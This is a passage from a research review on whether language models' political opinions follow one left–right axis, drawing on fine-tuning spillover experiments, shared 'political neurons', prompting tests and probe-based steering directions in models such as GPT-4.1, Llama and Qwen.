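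A model's own leanings might still shift all its characters in the same direction. Suchecki and Florès found that the average simulated European was about half a standard deviation more supportive of redistribution than the real average, and less supportive of teaching children obedience by a similar amount. They could not tell whether this came from training the models to be helpful and acceptable to users. A shift that affects every character equally would not change the participation ratio.

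## Does changing a model's view on one issue change its views on others?

Training a language model to take one side on economics usually moves its answers on other subjects, such as crime and health, in the same political direction. But some training data moves a model left on certain issues and right on others, which a single left–right axis can't explain.

Changing a model's view on one issue and checking its answers on issues absent from the training data tests structure more directly than measuring correlations between answers. If the model stored each issue separately, changing its view on taxes would not change its answers on abortion.

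If all the answers followed one axis, the result of any training would be:

shift on a topic = strength of the training × the topic's weight on the axis

If a model's answers varied along only one dimension, some datasets would move the model further than others, but its answers on different topics would always shift in the same proportions. If one dataset moves the answers on two topics in the same direction and another moves them in opposite directions, the answers must vary along at least two dimensions.

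Experiments on people have found different amounts of spillover. Coppock and Green found no clear spillover among political elites, and the same was true of members of the public. A later list of corrections, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, confirms that the pooled effect on other opinions was small and indistinguishable from zero. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found more spillover in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, where other attitudes generally changed along with the targeted one. A survey experiment is a much weaker intervention than retraining a network, so larger spillover in models wouldn't show that their opinions are more tightly connected than people's.

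### Two hundred answers about economics

The most detailed experiment on models is in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The right-leaning answer on the tax base stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one stresses the concentration of wealth. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers told Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on each set of answers.

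They use the term "breadth" for the range of untrained topics on which a model's answers shift. For each question, they calculate:

shift = average score after training − average score before training

GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The researchers average the shifts within each topic and count the topic as affected if the average differs significantly from zero.

| Topic | Right-wing economics | Left-wing economics | Balanced economics |
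|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten such topics | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Leisure | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Negative control | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

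Graham and colleagues report that left-wing training shifted views on unrelated topics by an average of +0.168, and right-wing training by −0.186. On the ten more ideological topics alone, both shifts averaged about 0.20 in size, moving GPT-4.1 from about 0.58 to roughly 0.78 or 0.38. The shifts on new economics questions were +0.24 and −0.26, so the spillover onto the ideological topics was about four-fifths as large as the intended change.

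The negative control is a set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these barely moved, although both small shifts were statistically significant. Training therefore didn't push the scores for every kind of answer in one direction.

Training on balanced economics answers also moved the model slightly to the right. Compared with this balanced model, training on right-wing economics produced an average shift of −0.15, and training on left-wing economics produced one of +0.25. This comparison better measures the effect of political slant because it removes any effect of training on economics itself.

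Some of the shift may be a change of style. The judge is instructed to look for implicit signals, such as whether an answer emphasises individuals or groups. A model that has learned to write like a free-market economist might mention incentives when asked about shopping, and the judge could score that as right-wing even if the model's recommendation hadn't changed.

The researchers therefore also had the models choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer in 159 pairs. The original model chose the left-wing answer 70% of the time, compared with 86% after left-wing training, 59% after balanced training and 42% after right-wing training. These percentages average over both orders of the options. Reversing the order changed the majority choice on 40% of the questions for the right-wing model and 18% for the original, so part of the right-wing model's apparent move to the right is a loss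 of stable preferences. Another version, trained on the same right-wing arguments in a conversational style, changed its majority choice on only 23% of the questions and chose the left-wing answer only 33% of the time, so the rightward shift is not just instability.

### Examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues use "amplification" to mean the extent to which training moves a model further than prompting with the same material. For the prompting comparison, they gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

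| Average shift | Five examples in the prompt | Training | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing data, new economics questions | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Right-wing data, ten other topics | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Left-wing data, new economics questions | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| Left-wing data, ten other topics | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Putting the left-wing examples in a prompt produced most of the spillover that training on them did, but putting the right-wing examples in a prompt produced almost none. The researchers suggest prompting as a low-compute way to predict how training will shift a model's views. This works for the left-wing data but not for the right-wing data. On criminal justice, prompting with the right-wing examples moved answers 0.07 to the left, while training on them moved answers 0.32 to the right.

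The base model's political lean might explain the difference. Examples of a snobbish preference for classical music also moved GPT-4.1 to the left, by an average of 0.11, although training on the same material moved it very slightly to the right. Opinionated examples of any kind may make GPT-4.1 less neutral, and its opinions usually lean left. If so, the shift after left-wing examples overstates how strongly the model connects economics with other issues.

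Training also made the models more likely to give extreme answers, including racist claims and defences of political violence. On 85 leading questions about far-right ideas, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after both right-wing economics training and balanced training. On a similar set about far-left ideas, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 after right-wing training and to 0.37 after left-wing training. A move along a left–right axis should have made the right-wing model less sympathetic to far-left ideas. Much of the increase probably occurred because the models became more willing to accept whatever a leading question assumes.

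### Other tests and another model

Graham and colleagues also tested the models on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, measuring how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The gap was 0.047 for the original model, 0.072 for the economically left-wing model and 0.008 for the economically right-wing one. The spillover varied by topic. The left-wing and right-wing models differed by 0.24 on a 2020 set of questions about guns, but by only 0.01 on questions about race in America. The score can change only on questions that Democrats and Republicans answer differently, so a small change doesn't prove that a topic was unaffected.

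The next table gives each model's scores on the Political Compass, where negative numbers mean left or libertarian, and its closest match on a German voting-advice questionnaire. The country-music model was trained on 100 short answers that favour country music.

| Training data | Economic score | Social score | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.4 | −8.1 | Greens |
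| Left-wing economics | −10.0 | −9.5 | Die Linke (left) |
| Balanced economics | −3.5 | −5.7 | Greens |
| Right-wing economics, academic style | −4.0 | −6.6 | Greens |
| Right-wing economics, conversational style | +1.4 | −6.0 | FDP (free-market) |
| Country music | +3.4 | +6.1 | AfD (far right) |

The academic right-wing model ended up slightly to the left of the balanced one, so its right-wing arguments can't account for its rightward move on this test. The conversational version went further right, but mainly on economics, where its score rose by 9.8 points, compared with 2.2 on social issues. The country-music model's economic and social scores moved by 11.8 and 14.2 points. If one axis governed both scores, they would have moved in the same proportions in both models. The free-market and country-music models resembled different parts of the political right and matched different German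 parties.

The country-music answers contain more than musical taste. One recommends older songs for children partly because their lyrics are cleaner, which hints at social conservatism.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Training on left-wing economics moved its average score by +0.09 and training on right-wing economics moved it by −0.04, but training on balanced economics moved it by −0.06. The judge's scores therefore support spillover from left-wing arguments, but not from right-wing ones. In a forced-choice test, right-wing training had a larger effect than balanced training, though the researchers seem to have presented the options in only one order.

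Adding 200 ordinary requests for help to the economics data reduced the spillover in GPT-4.1. The left-wing shift halved to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten topics. The right-wing shift shrank to −0.02 and was significant only on the environment and on science and technology. Graham and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to GPT-4.1's initial left lean. The original GPT-4.1 also wrote the answers to the added requests, so those answers probably moved the model back towards its original behaviour.

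More realistic data had similar effects. Fifty pieces of workplace advice that emphasized diversity and inclusion moved the average score by +0.152, nearly as much as the 200 left-wing economics answers. Policy explainers written by people at think tanks moved it by −0.07 and +0.11. However, the explainers were openly political, and the left-wing set covered several issues.

### Classical music, food safety and sports teams

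The clearest evidence against a single axis comes from 150 questions about musical aesthetics. Graham and colleagues trained one model on answers that treat classical music as superior and taste as something people must cultivate. The table compares the resulting shifts with those from two right-wing datasets.

| Topic | Right-wing economics (GPT-4.1) | Country music (GPT-4.1) | Classical music (GPT-4.1) | Classical music (Gemma) |
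|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.31 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | −0.27 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

Right-wing economics moved GPT-4.1 to the right on both the environment and personal relationships. Classical music moved it left on the environment and right on personal relationships, and both shifts are statistically significant. The same split appeared in Gemma, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The average shift over ten topics was only about −0.03 in GPT-4.1, which would look like no effect.

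In Gemma, even country music moved answers in both directions. They went right on cultural taste (−0.17) and left on non-Western politics (+0.10).

Training on food safety also shifted a model's answers on other topics along an axis from scientific to credulous thinking. The researchers wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions: scientific, accurate but in the tone of a wellness magazine, and false. After training on the accurate wellness answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 higher for credulity on health, 0.46 higher on hiring and 0.53 higher on architecture. Training on the false answers raised these scores by 0.88, 0.77 and 0.71.

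These figures partly measure tone, because scores on the hobby questions also rose, by 0.27 and 0.59. More convincing evidence comes from a test of behaviour in which users described dangerous false beliefs, such as a reason to stop taking insulin. The original model's average score for pushing back was 0.74, which fell to 0.58 after training on the accurate wellness answers and to 0.10 after training on the false ones. The model trained on false answers also had similarly high extremity scores on far-right questions (0.63) and far-left ones (0.60), so its credulity wasn't tied to either side.

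Training models to favour certain sports teams had a less orderly effect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 answers naming favourite teams from the American South and another on 98 answers naming favourite teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

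On nine political questions chosen in advance, both models' answers moved away from the original model's but were usually similar to each other. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, while the original answered 5.

Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain their more surprising ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The teams' regions probably mattered little, since opposite datasets had similar effects. The models also had little from which to infer a character, because every example repeated the same question and answered it with only a team's name.

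### Political neurons

Some spillover happens because different issues share parts of the network. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these shared parts in four small Llama and Qwen models. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer.

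For each topic, they trained one copy of a model to the left and another to the right. They then ran the same text through both copies and recorded the activation of every neuron, meaning a single unit in the network's feed-forward layers. Each neuron's score is the typical size of the difference between the two copies:

score = √(average of (activation in right-wing copy − activation in left-wing copy)²)

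The researchers selected the highest-scoring 5% of neurons for each topic. Those selected for all six topics, about 4.35% of the network, are called "general political neurons". The remaining 0.65% for each topic are called "topic-specific", though this label would also cover a neuron selected for five of the six topics.

About 87% of the neurons selected for any topic were therefore also selected for the other five. This overlap may not be entirely political, because the score doesn't adjust for how active a neuron normally is. A neuron that varies a lot in any text could qualify for every topic. Training copies on opposite sides of a non-political question, such as whether tea or coffee is better, would show how many of the same neurons are selected there too.

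Zhang and colleagues tested the neurons' effects by copying their activations from a right-wing model into the original model as it generated text. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on all the topics, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected one topic.

They then repeated the right-wing training while keeping the general neurons fixed. The table shows the shift on the five topics absent from training, averaged over the six choices of training topic. Positions run from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

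| Model | Normal training | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |

The paper reports that freezing the general neurons reduced spillover to other topics by an average of 20%. In three of the four models, that figure matches the absolute fall of about 0.2 points, while the relative reduction is a third or more. Freezing random neurons had little effect, and models with frozen general neurons still changed their views on the topic they were learning. The general neurons therefore contribute to spillover, but about 60–67% of it remained when they were frozen.

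Freezing more neurons didn't remove the remaining spillover. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on crime, freezing the neurons selected with a 5% threshold reduced spillover from 0.85 to 0.43, but a 25% threshold reduced it only to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues say the larger selection separates general from specific neurons less precisely. But the larger set also contains the original general neurons, so if those were the only route for spillover, freezing it should have blocked at least as much. The network can apparently learn a broad political shift through other neurons.

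This experiment can't show whether the shared structure has one dimension or several. The training answers are openly left-wing or right-wing, and the judge had to label each response as one or the other. A model that moved left on some questions within a topic and right on others would only appear to have moved less.

### Which political combinations can a prompt produce?

A prompt that describes a political character also changes a model's answers on issues the prompt doesn't mention. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an online test called 8values. Its 70 statements cover four axes: economic (left to market), government (liberty to authority), society (progress to tradition) and diplomatic (world to nation).

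In one experiment, researchers prompted models to take each combination of a position on economics and a position on government. The table shows how far the models ended up from the target corner of a square map with 100-point sides.

| Model | Left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners | Left-authoritarian and right-libertarian corners |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 27.7 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8 | 49.4 |
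| DeepSeek v3.1 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 44.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 28.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.4 | 32.7 |

Six of the seven models came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, while Grok came about equally close to all four. When Bućan and colleagues combined economic positions with positions on society, all seven models came 5.8 to 12.9 points closer to left-progressive and right-traditional than to the other two combinations.

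The models favour familiar combinations of views, but they aren't confined to one axis. If they could move only along the line from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian, they could get no closer to either of the other corners than the centre of the map, 70.7 points away. Their actual distances from those corners were between 32 and 50 points, and four of the models landed in all four requested quadrants.

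The economic and government prompts didn't mention progress or tradition, but they also moved the models on that axis. The right-authoritarian prompt put every model on the traditional side, and the other three left every model on the progressive side. However, scores on the diplomatic axis, which was also unmentioned, stayed near the centre in the main experiment, where the prompts were about economics or social authority.

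The test may cause some of this preference. Unlike the Political Compass, 8values has statements that count towards more than one axis, so some combinations of scores are impossible. Calculating which combinations are possible would show how much of the preference comes from the models. Like the results from simulated survey respondents, these results also describe characters the models play, not the models' default answers.

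### Why does spillover happen?

Graham and colleagues favour the explanation that a model infers a persona, the kind of person who would write the training answers, and then responds as that person on other subjects. This would explain why classical music moved answers in both directions, since a snobbish professor might care about the environment and still hold traditional views about relationships. It would also explain why rewriting the economics answers in the ordinary tone of a chatbot, with the same arguments, reduced the average shifts from −0.20 to −0.13 and from +0.20 to +0.16.

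In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that ten models responded to hints about a user's political identity, moving towards the position implied by the user's wording or stated ideology. But a model could adapt to its audience in this way without adopting a persona of its own.

A weakness of the persona explanation is that someone can invent a character to fit almost any pattern after seeing it. Terry's advance prediction, based on the politics associated with each region, failed. Describing a free-market economist in a prompt also changed GPT-4.1's tone more than its views, although a description may influence a model less than training does.

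A simpler explanation is that these views are correlated in the original training text. People who argue for lower taxes on capital often argue against environmental regulation too, so making one argument more likely could make the other more likely even if the model doesn't infer a character. Such associations appear to be widespread. Six models from different companies, working without labels, agreed with the researchers 92% of the time about which musical preferences and test answers were left-wing or right-wing.

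One result fits this explanation better than the persona one. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in a road. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" and similar options 47% of the time. Models changed to hold right-wing economic views chose them 54–55% of the time, and models changed to hold left-wing ones 39–42%. Choices between east and west didn't change. A conservative economist has no reason to prefer turning right, but the words "left" and "right" also have political meanings.

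If spillover follows correlations in text, it should be weak between subjects that people rarely discuss together. Shifting Gemma toward left-wing economics moved its answers on criminal justice by 0.13 but its answers on Chinese politics by only 0.01. This is only suggestive, because Gemma might be cautious about China, which could produce the same result.

Shared features explain how a change could spread between issues, whatever caused the features to form. If several issues use the same neurons, or the same direction of the kind researchers read with probes, training on one issue will alter the model's views on the others. The freezing experiments support this explanation for part of the spillover. They are also compatible with the other two explanations, because a network could use shared neurons to represent a type of person or a set of arguments that often appear together.

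Training on an unusual combination of views could help distinguish the persona explanation from the text explanation. Researchers could train one model on arguments for left-wing economics and traditional views about family, written in the voice of one believable person, and another on the same arguments in two distinct voices. If models infer a persona, the first model should shift toward the other opinions of people who hold both views, and the second should not. If only correlations between arguments matter, both models should shift similarly.

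## Is there a left–right direction inside the network?

Researchers have found a direction in the activations of several small language models that separates left-wing from right-wing text. Adding it to the activations changes the political slant of what the models write. These results don't show that a model's political values have only one dimension, because a network that represented economic and social views separately would give the same results if the two usually went together in the data.

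Zhang and colleagues found shared neurons, but comparing directions is a finer test because two directions can involve the same neurons and still be independent.

### How a probe finds a direction

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property from a network's activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all from 2023. They wrote one prompt for each of 552 American politicians, almost all members of the 2019–21 Congress. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and ended with "In 2019, [name] said that".

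Before the model wrote anything, they recorded the output of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Each model has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and each head produces a list of 128 numbers. A separate probe for each head multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise:

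sum over politicians of (score − θ · x)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Here x is the head's output and θ is the list of weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting noise in a small sample, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Because θ has one weight for each number in x, it is also a direction in the head's activation space. Moving the activation along θ makes the probe's prediction for the politician more conservative.

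Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives rank correlations, except in the last row, which gives the correlation between steering strength and the political slant of the resulting text.

| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best single head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
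| Average prediction of the best 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best single head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, using the politicians' probes | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

Non-linear probes, which can fit curved patterns, did hardly any better than linear ones, so a straight line captures nearly all the information these probes could find. With shuffled scores, the best head reached only about 0.15, roughly the highest value expected by chance among 1,024 heads.

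A correlation of 0.85 seems to require detailed knowledge of each politician, but most of it could come from party. If two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, a probe that identifies everyone's party but ranks the members of each party at random will score 0.75. In general:

overall rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × rank correlation within parties

A score of 0.85 therefore requires a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party, assuming that the probe never mistakes a politician's party.

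Without retraining, the same probes also ranked 400 news outlets in roughly the order that human analysts did, so the direction is not specific to politicians. In both cases, though, the prompt contains a name whose political reputation probably appears often in the training text.

### Steering with the probe's weights

Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. As the model generates each word, the researchers replace the output of the most predictive heads with:

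x + α × σ × θ

σ is the typical variation in the head's activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Kim and colleagues had the models write 1,134 short texts on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each one was. Its ratings closely matched those of ten human raters on a sample of 21 texts.

Pushing the activations in the conservative direction made the text more conservative on all nine issues. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. In Llama 2, steering the first 21 layers worked, but steering the last 11 had almost no effect. When α was beyond ±30, most of the text was incoherent.

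The nine issues did not include taxes or welfare. But steering also shifted Llama 2's slant as expected when it wrote about the 2023 strike by American car workers, which took place after its training data ended. The correlation between steering and slant was 0.47 across 21 texts, so the left–right direction seems to affect writing on at least some economic subjects.

### Why one score gives one direction

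A probe trained to predict a single number returns a single direction, even if the network has several political dimensions. Suppose a head has two outputs, e for economic conservatism and c for cultural conservatism, and e equals c for each member of Congress. Using e alone, c alone or their average would predict the politicians' scores equally well. Ridge regression would return the average, because its penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is ½ for two weights of ½ and 1 for a single weight of 1.

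This probe would predict almost perfectly, and a non-linear probe could hardly improve on it. Steering with it would move the model on both economic and cultural issues. Kim and colleagues' main results would therefore look much the same whether the network had one political dimension or two. The difference would show only for people whose economic and cultural views diverge, such as someone far left on economics and far right on culture, whom the probe would place in the centre.

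Kim and colleagues applied Llama 2 probes trained on American politics to 411 political parties around the world and found a rank correlation of 0.53 between the probes' predictions and the parties' left–right scores. The correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak or even negative in some other countries. The American direction may fit those countries' politics badly, or the model may contain little information about their parties.

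### Do European politicians use the same heads?

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Their left–right scores came from their votes, as DW-NOMINATE scores do. As a control, Nourji asked the models only to reverse the letters in American politicians' names.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
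|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, best head | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, reversing names | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, best head | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Similarity of head rankings, Congress and European Parliament | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The probes worked less well for Europeans. Probes for US Congresses from the same years scored between 0.80 and 0.87, so the age of the data isn't the main reason. Nourji suggests that European members may appear less often in English training text, or that the European left–right dimension may differ from the American one.

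The name-reversal scores are close to 0.75, the score a probe could reach by detecting only party. A politician's name alone apparently activates information about their politics, even when the task is unrelated to politics.

The heads that best predicted American ideology were also among the best for European ideology. The rankings from the name-reversal task were less similar to the other two (0.48 to 0.62), which Nourji takes as evidence of a partly shared political structure. But the Congress and European Parliament prompts were almost identical, while the name-reversal task used a different prompt, so any head that carries information about a named speaker might rank highly in both political tasks. Using the same political prompts to predict something unrelated to politics, such as the politicians' ages, would show how much of the overlap is political.

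Even if the overlap is political, the same heads could encode American and European ideology along different directions. A head with 128 outputs has room for two directions at right angles, one for each.

### What remains after removing the direction

Later work found a similar direction in a newer model using politicians' tweets instead of their names. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify the party behind 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The activations in the first few layers contained little information about party. At layer 18, the probe had a 94.5% chance of scoring a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one (an AUC of 0.945).

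Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a much worse direction, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam interprets the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but the same gap could arise if it had only one. Suppose one number in the activation is party (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, and another number is that same noise alone. The party averages differ only on the first number, so subtracting them gives a direction that uses only that number and has an AUC of about 0.71. A trained probe learns to subtract the second number from the first, which removes the noise and gives a perfect score.

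Tam's other evidence for several components is stronger. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of learned features, and found that the partisan direction combines many narrower ones. One feature responded to Republican tweets about tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. Some of these features may detect topics instead of opinions. If Democrats tweet about voting rights more often, a feature that detects the subject will help predict party.

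When Tam removed the direction from the model's activations, the generated text didn't reliably become neutral. The model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning about patient care, and it generated a claim that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Other political directions may have remained, or later layers may have rebuilt the removed one.

Adding the direction also had mixed effects. Steering reversed the model's stance on Medicare for All, but the model's answers opposed repealing Obamacare whether Tam steered it left or right. Leftward steering produced an invented quotation from Barack Obama against expanding the Supreme Court. These are only a few of the 150 prompts Tam tested, but they show that the direction doesn't control the stance on every issue.

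### Does the direction work on other tasks?

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2026) used probes like those of Kim and colleagues to steer models on different tasks. When Llama 2 judged the bias of 240 political statements, steering it left made it call more of them conservative, as if its idea of the centre had also moved left. Steering Llama 3.1 left mostly had the reverse effect, so steering in the same political direction can have opposite effects on the same task in two models.

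Steering had much less effect on simulated votes. Models told to answer as a liberal always favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump. When models were told to answer as a conservative, rightward steering moved Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 slightly towards Trump but made Llama 2 more likely to choose Biden. Zhang's 2025 version of the paper concluded that models encode ideology in "multiple, partially disentangled latent structures".

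The voting results are weak evidence for that conclusion. A simulated liberal who already votes for Biden can't move further left, and an instruction to play a liberal may overpower the steering. Starting points also matter with prompts. Bućan and colleagues found that prompts moved models about twice as far towards authority as towards liberty, and they attribute such asymmetries largely to where the models started.

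Zhang also found that a direction learned from politicians' names carried over to images. In Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and images, readings from 550 official portraits correlated at 0.54 with the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores. Zhang suggests that a shared direction links identity, party and ideology. But the model may have recognised the faces, and as with names, the correlation could come mostly from the wide gap between the two parties.

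### Separate directions for separate subjects

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) learned a direction for each of four subjects instead of starting with one left–right score. The subjects are economic, diplomatic, civil (liberty to authority) and social, based on the axes of the 8values test. They had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing responses to 970 news headlines, then recorded the activations of eight small models as the models processed them.

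One of Hu and colleagues' methods, RepE, subtracts the activations for paired left-wing and right-wing statements and takes the first principal component of the differences. They then compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28. They conclude that early layers confuse left-wing and right-wing concepts and later layers disentangle them.

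Neither number fits a single left–right axis. Equality is the left-wing end of its scale and authority is the right-wing end of its own, so their similarity should be close to −1 if both scales lay on one axis.

The 0.85 similarity in layer 8 probably has little to do with politics. Early layers mainly process words and local patterns, and the researchers' plots show left-wing and right-wing statements almost overlapping there. The largest difference within pairs might be phrasing or length, which would affect economic and civil statements alike. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary until the researcher uses the political labels to set it. If the component barely separates left from right, the sign is almost random, and the similarity could as easily have been −0.85. RepE often failed to find a useful political direction. Even at its best layers, its average accuracy was only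 50–54% in four of the eight models.

By layer 28, the directions are nearly independent, with a slight left–right alignment. Equality and liberty, both left-wing here, have a similarity of +0.17, where the liberty direction is the authority direction reversed. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for similarities between random directions in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. The alignment is much larger than random directions would produce, although directions learned from real text tend to be more alike than random ones.

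The participation ratio can summarise a set of directions if it is calculated from cosine similarities instead of correlations. If every pair of Hu and colleagues' four directions had a similarity of 0.17, the ratio would be 3.7, and if every pair had 0.85, it would be 1.3. The lower ratio would make layer 8 look nearly one-dimensional, but it wouldn't show that the shared dimension isn't left–right.

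### Different topics or different values?

Directions learned from different topics can differ even if the model has only one political axis, because each side uses different words on different subjects. Economic statements contrast redistribution with deregulation, for example, while civil ones contrast free expression with censorship. Comparing responses to the same headline removes much of the subject matter, but these differences in wording remain.

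Suppose each learned direction consists of a shared left–right part and a part specific to its topic, and the topic parts are unrelated. If the shared part has the same weight in both directions, then:

cosine similarity = shared part's squared length / whole direction's squared length

A similarity of 0.17 could then mean that a common left–right axis makes up 17% of each direction and topic vocabulary the other 83%. If only the common part determined the network's stance, its answers would follow one axis. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer network, and Kim and colleagues found that steering such late layers in Llama 2 barely affected the politics of the text.

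The data could also make the directions too similar. The instructions to GPT-4o specified a general political leaning as well as a position on the subject, so its stereotype of a left-wing speaker may appear in all four sets of statements.

Hu and colleagues also tested their probes on statements from other sources, including the 8values questionnaire. In one comparison, they applied each single-subject probe to statements on all four subjects. They report that their probes stayed accurate, while a probe trained on left–right data not divided by subject did worse. If each subject supplied the same number of statements, a probe that was perfect on its own subject and guessed on the other three would score 62.5%. A much higher score would mean the subjects share a left–right component, which would count against treating them as fully separate.

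Other researchers have used more than one direction. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, derived steering vectors from Political Compass statements for more than one ideological axis. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, represented each concept by a set of directions, called a subspace. Their method keeps the directions along which activations vary strongly and shrinks the others. In Gemma 2 2B, the subspaces for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those for political leaning and sentiment (positive or negative) overlapped by about 0.19.

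The researchers then steered the model towards abortion while suppressing LGBTQ rights. The probability of choosing an answer only about abortion rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of choosing one only about LGBTQ rights fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The two issues are therefore at least partly separable. But the questions were about what the government's top priority should be, so the shift may reflect which topic the model mentions rather than which side it takes. The subspaces have the same problem, because they pool statements from both sides of each issue.

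The study's measure of effective dimensionality is weak evidence of how many political dimensions exist. In the same model, it gave 197.3 for political leaning and 196.4 for sentiment, both close to the maximum of 200 set by the number of sentences used.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better test would use matched left-wing and right-wing statements to train a separate probe on each of several issues, such as taxes, health care, abortion and immigration, and then test each probe on the other issues. Researchers would also steer the model with each probe's direction and measure its answers on those other issues. This would extend the retraining experiments by Graham and colleagues to the model's internal representations.

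| | One left–right axis | Separate economic and social axes | Separate issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax probe tested on health care | Accurate | Accurate | Near chance |
| Tax probe tested on abortion | Accurate | Near chance | Near chance |
| Steering with the tax direction | Moves all issues in fixed proportions | Moves mainly economic issues | Moves only taxes |

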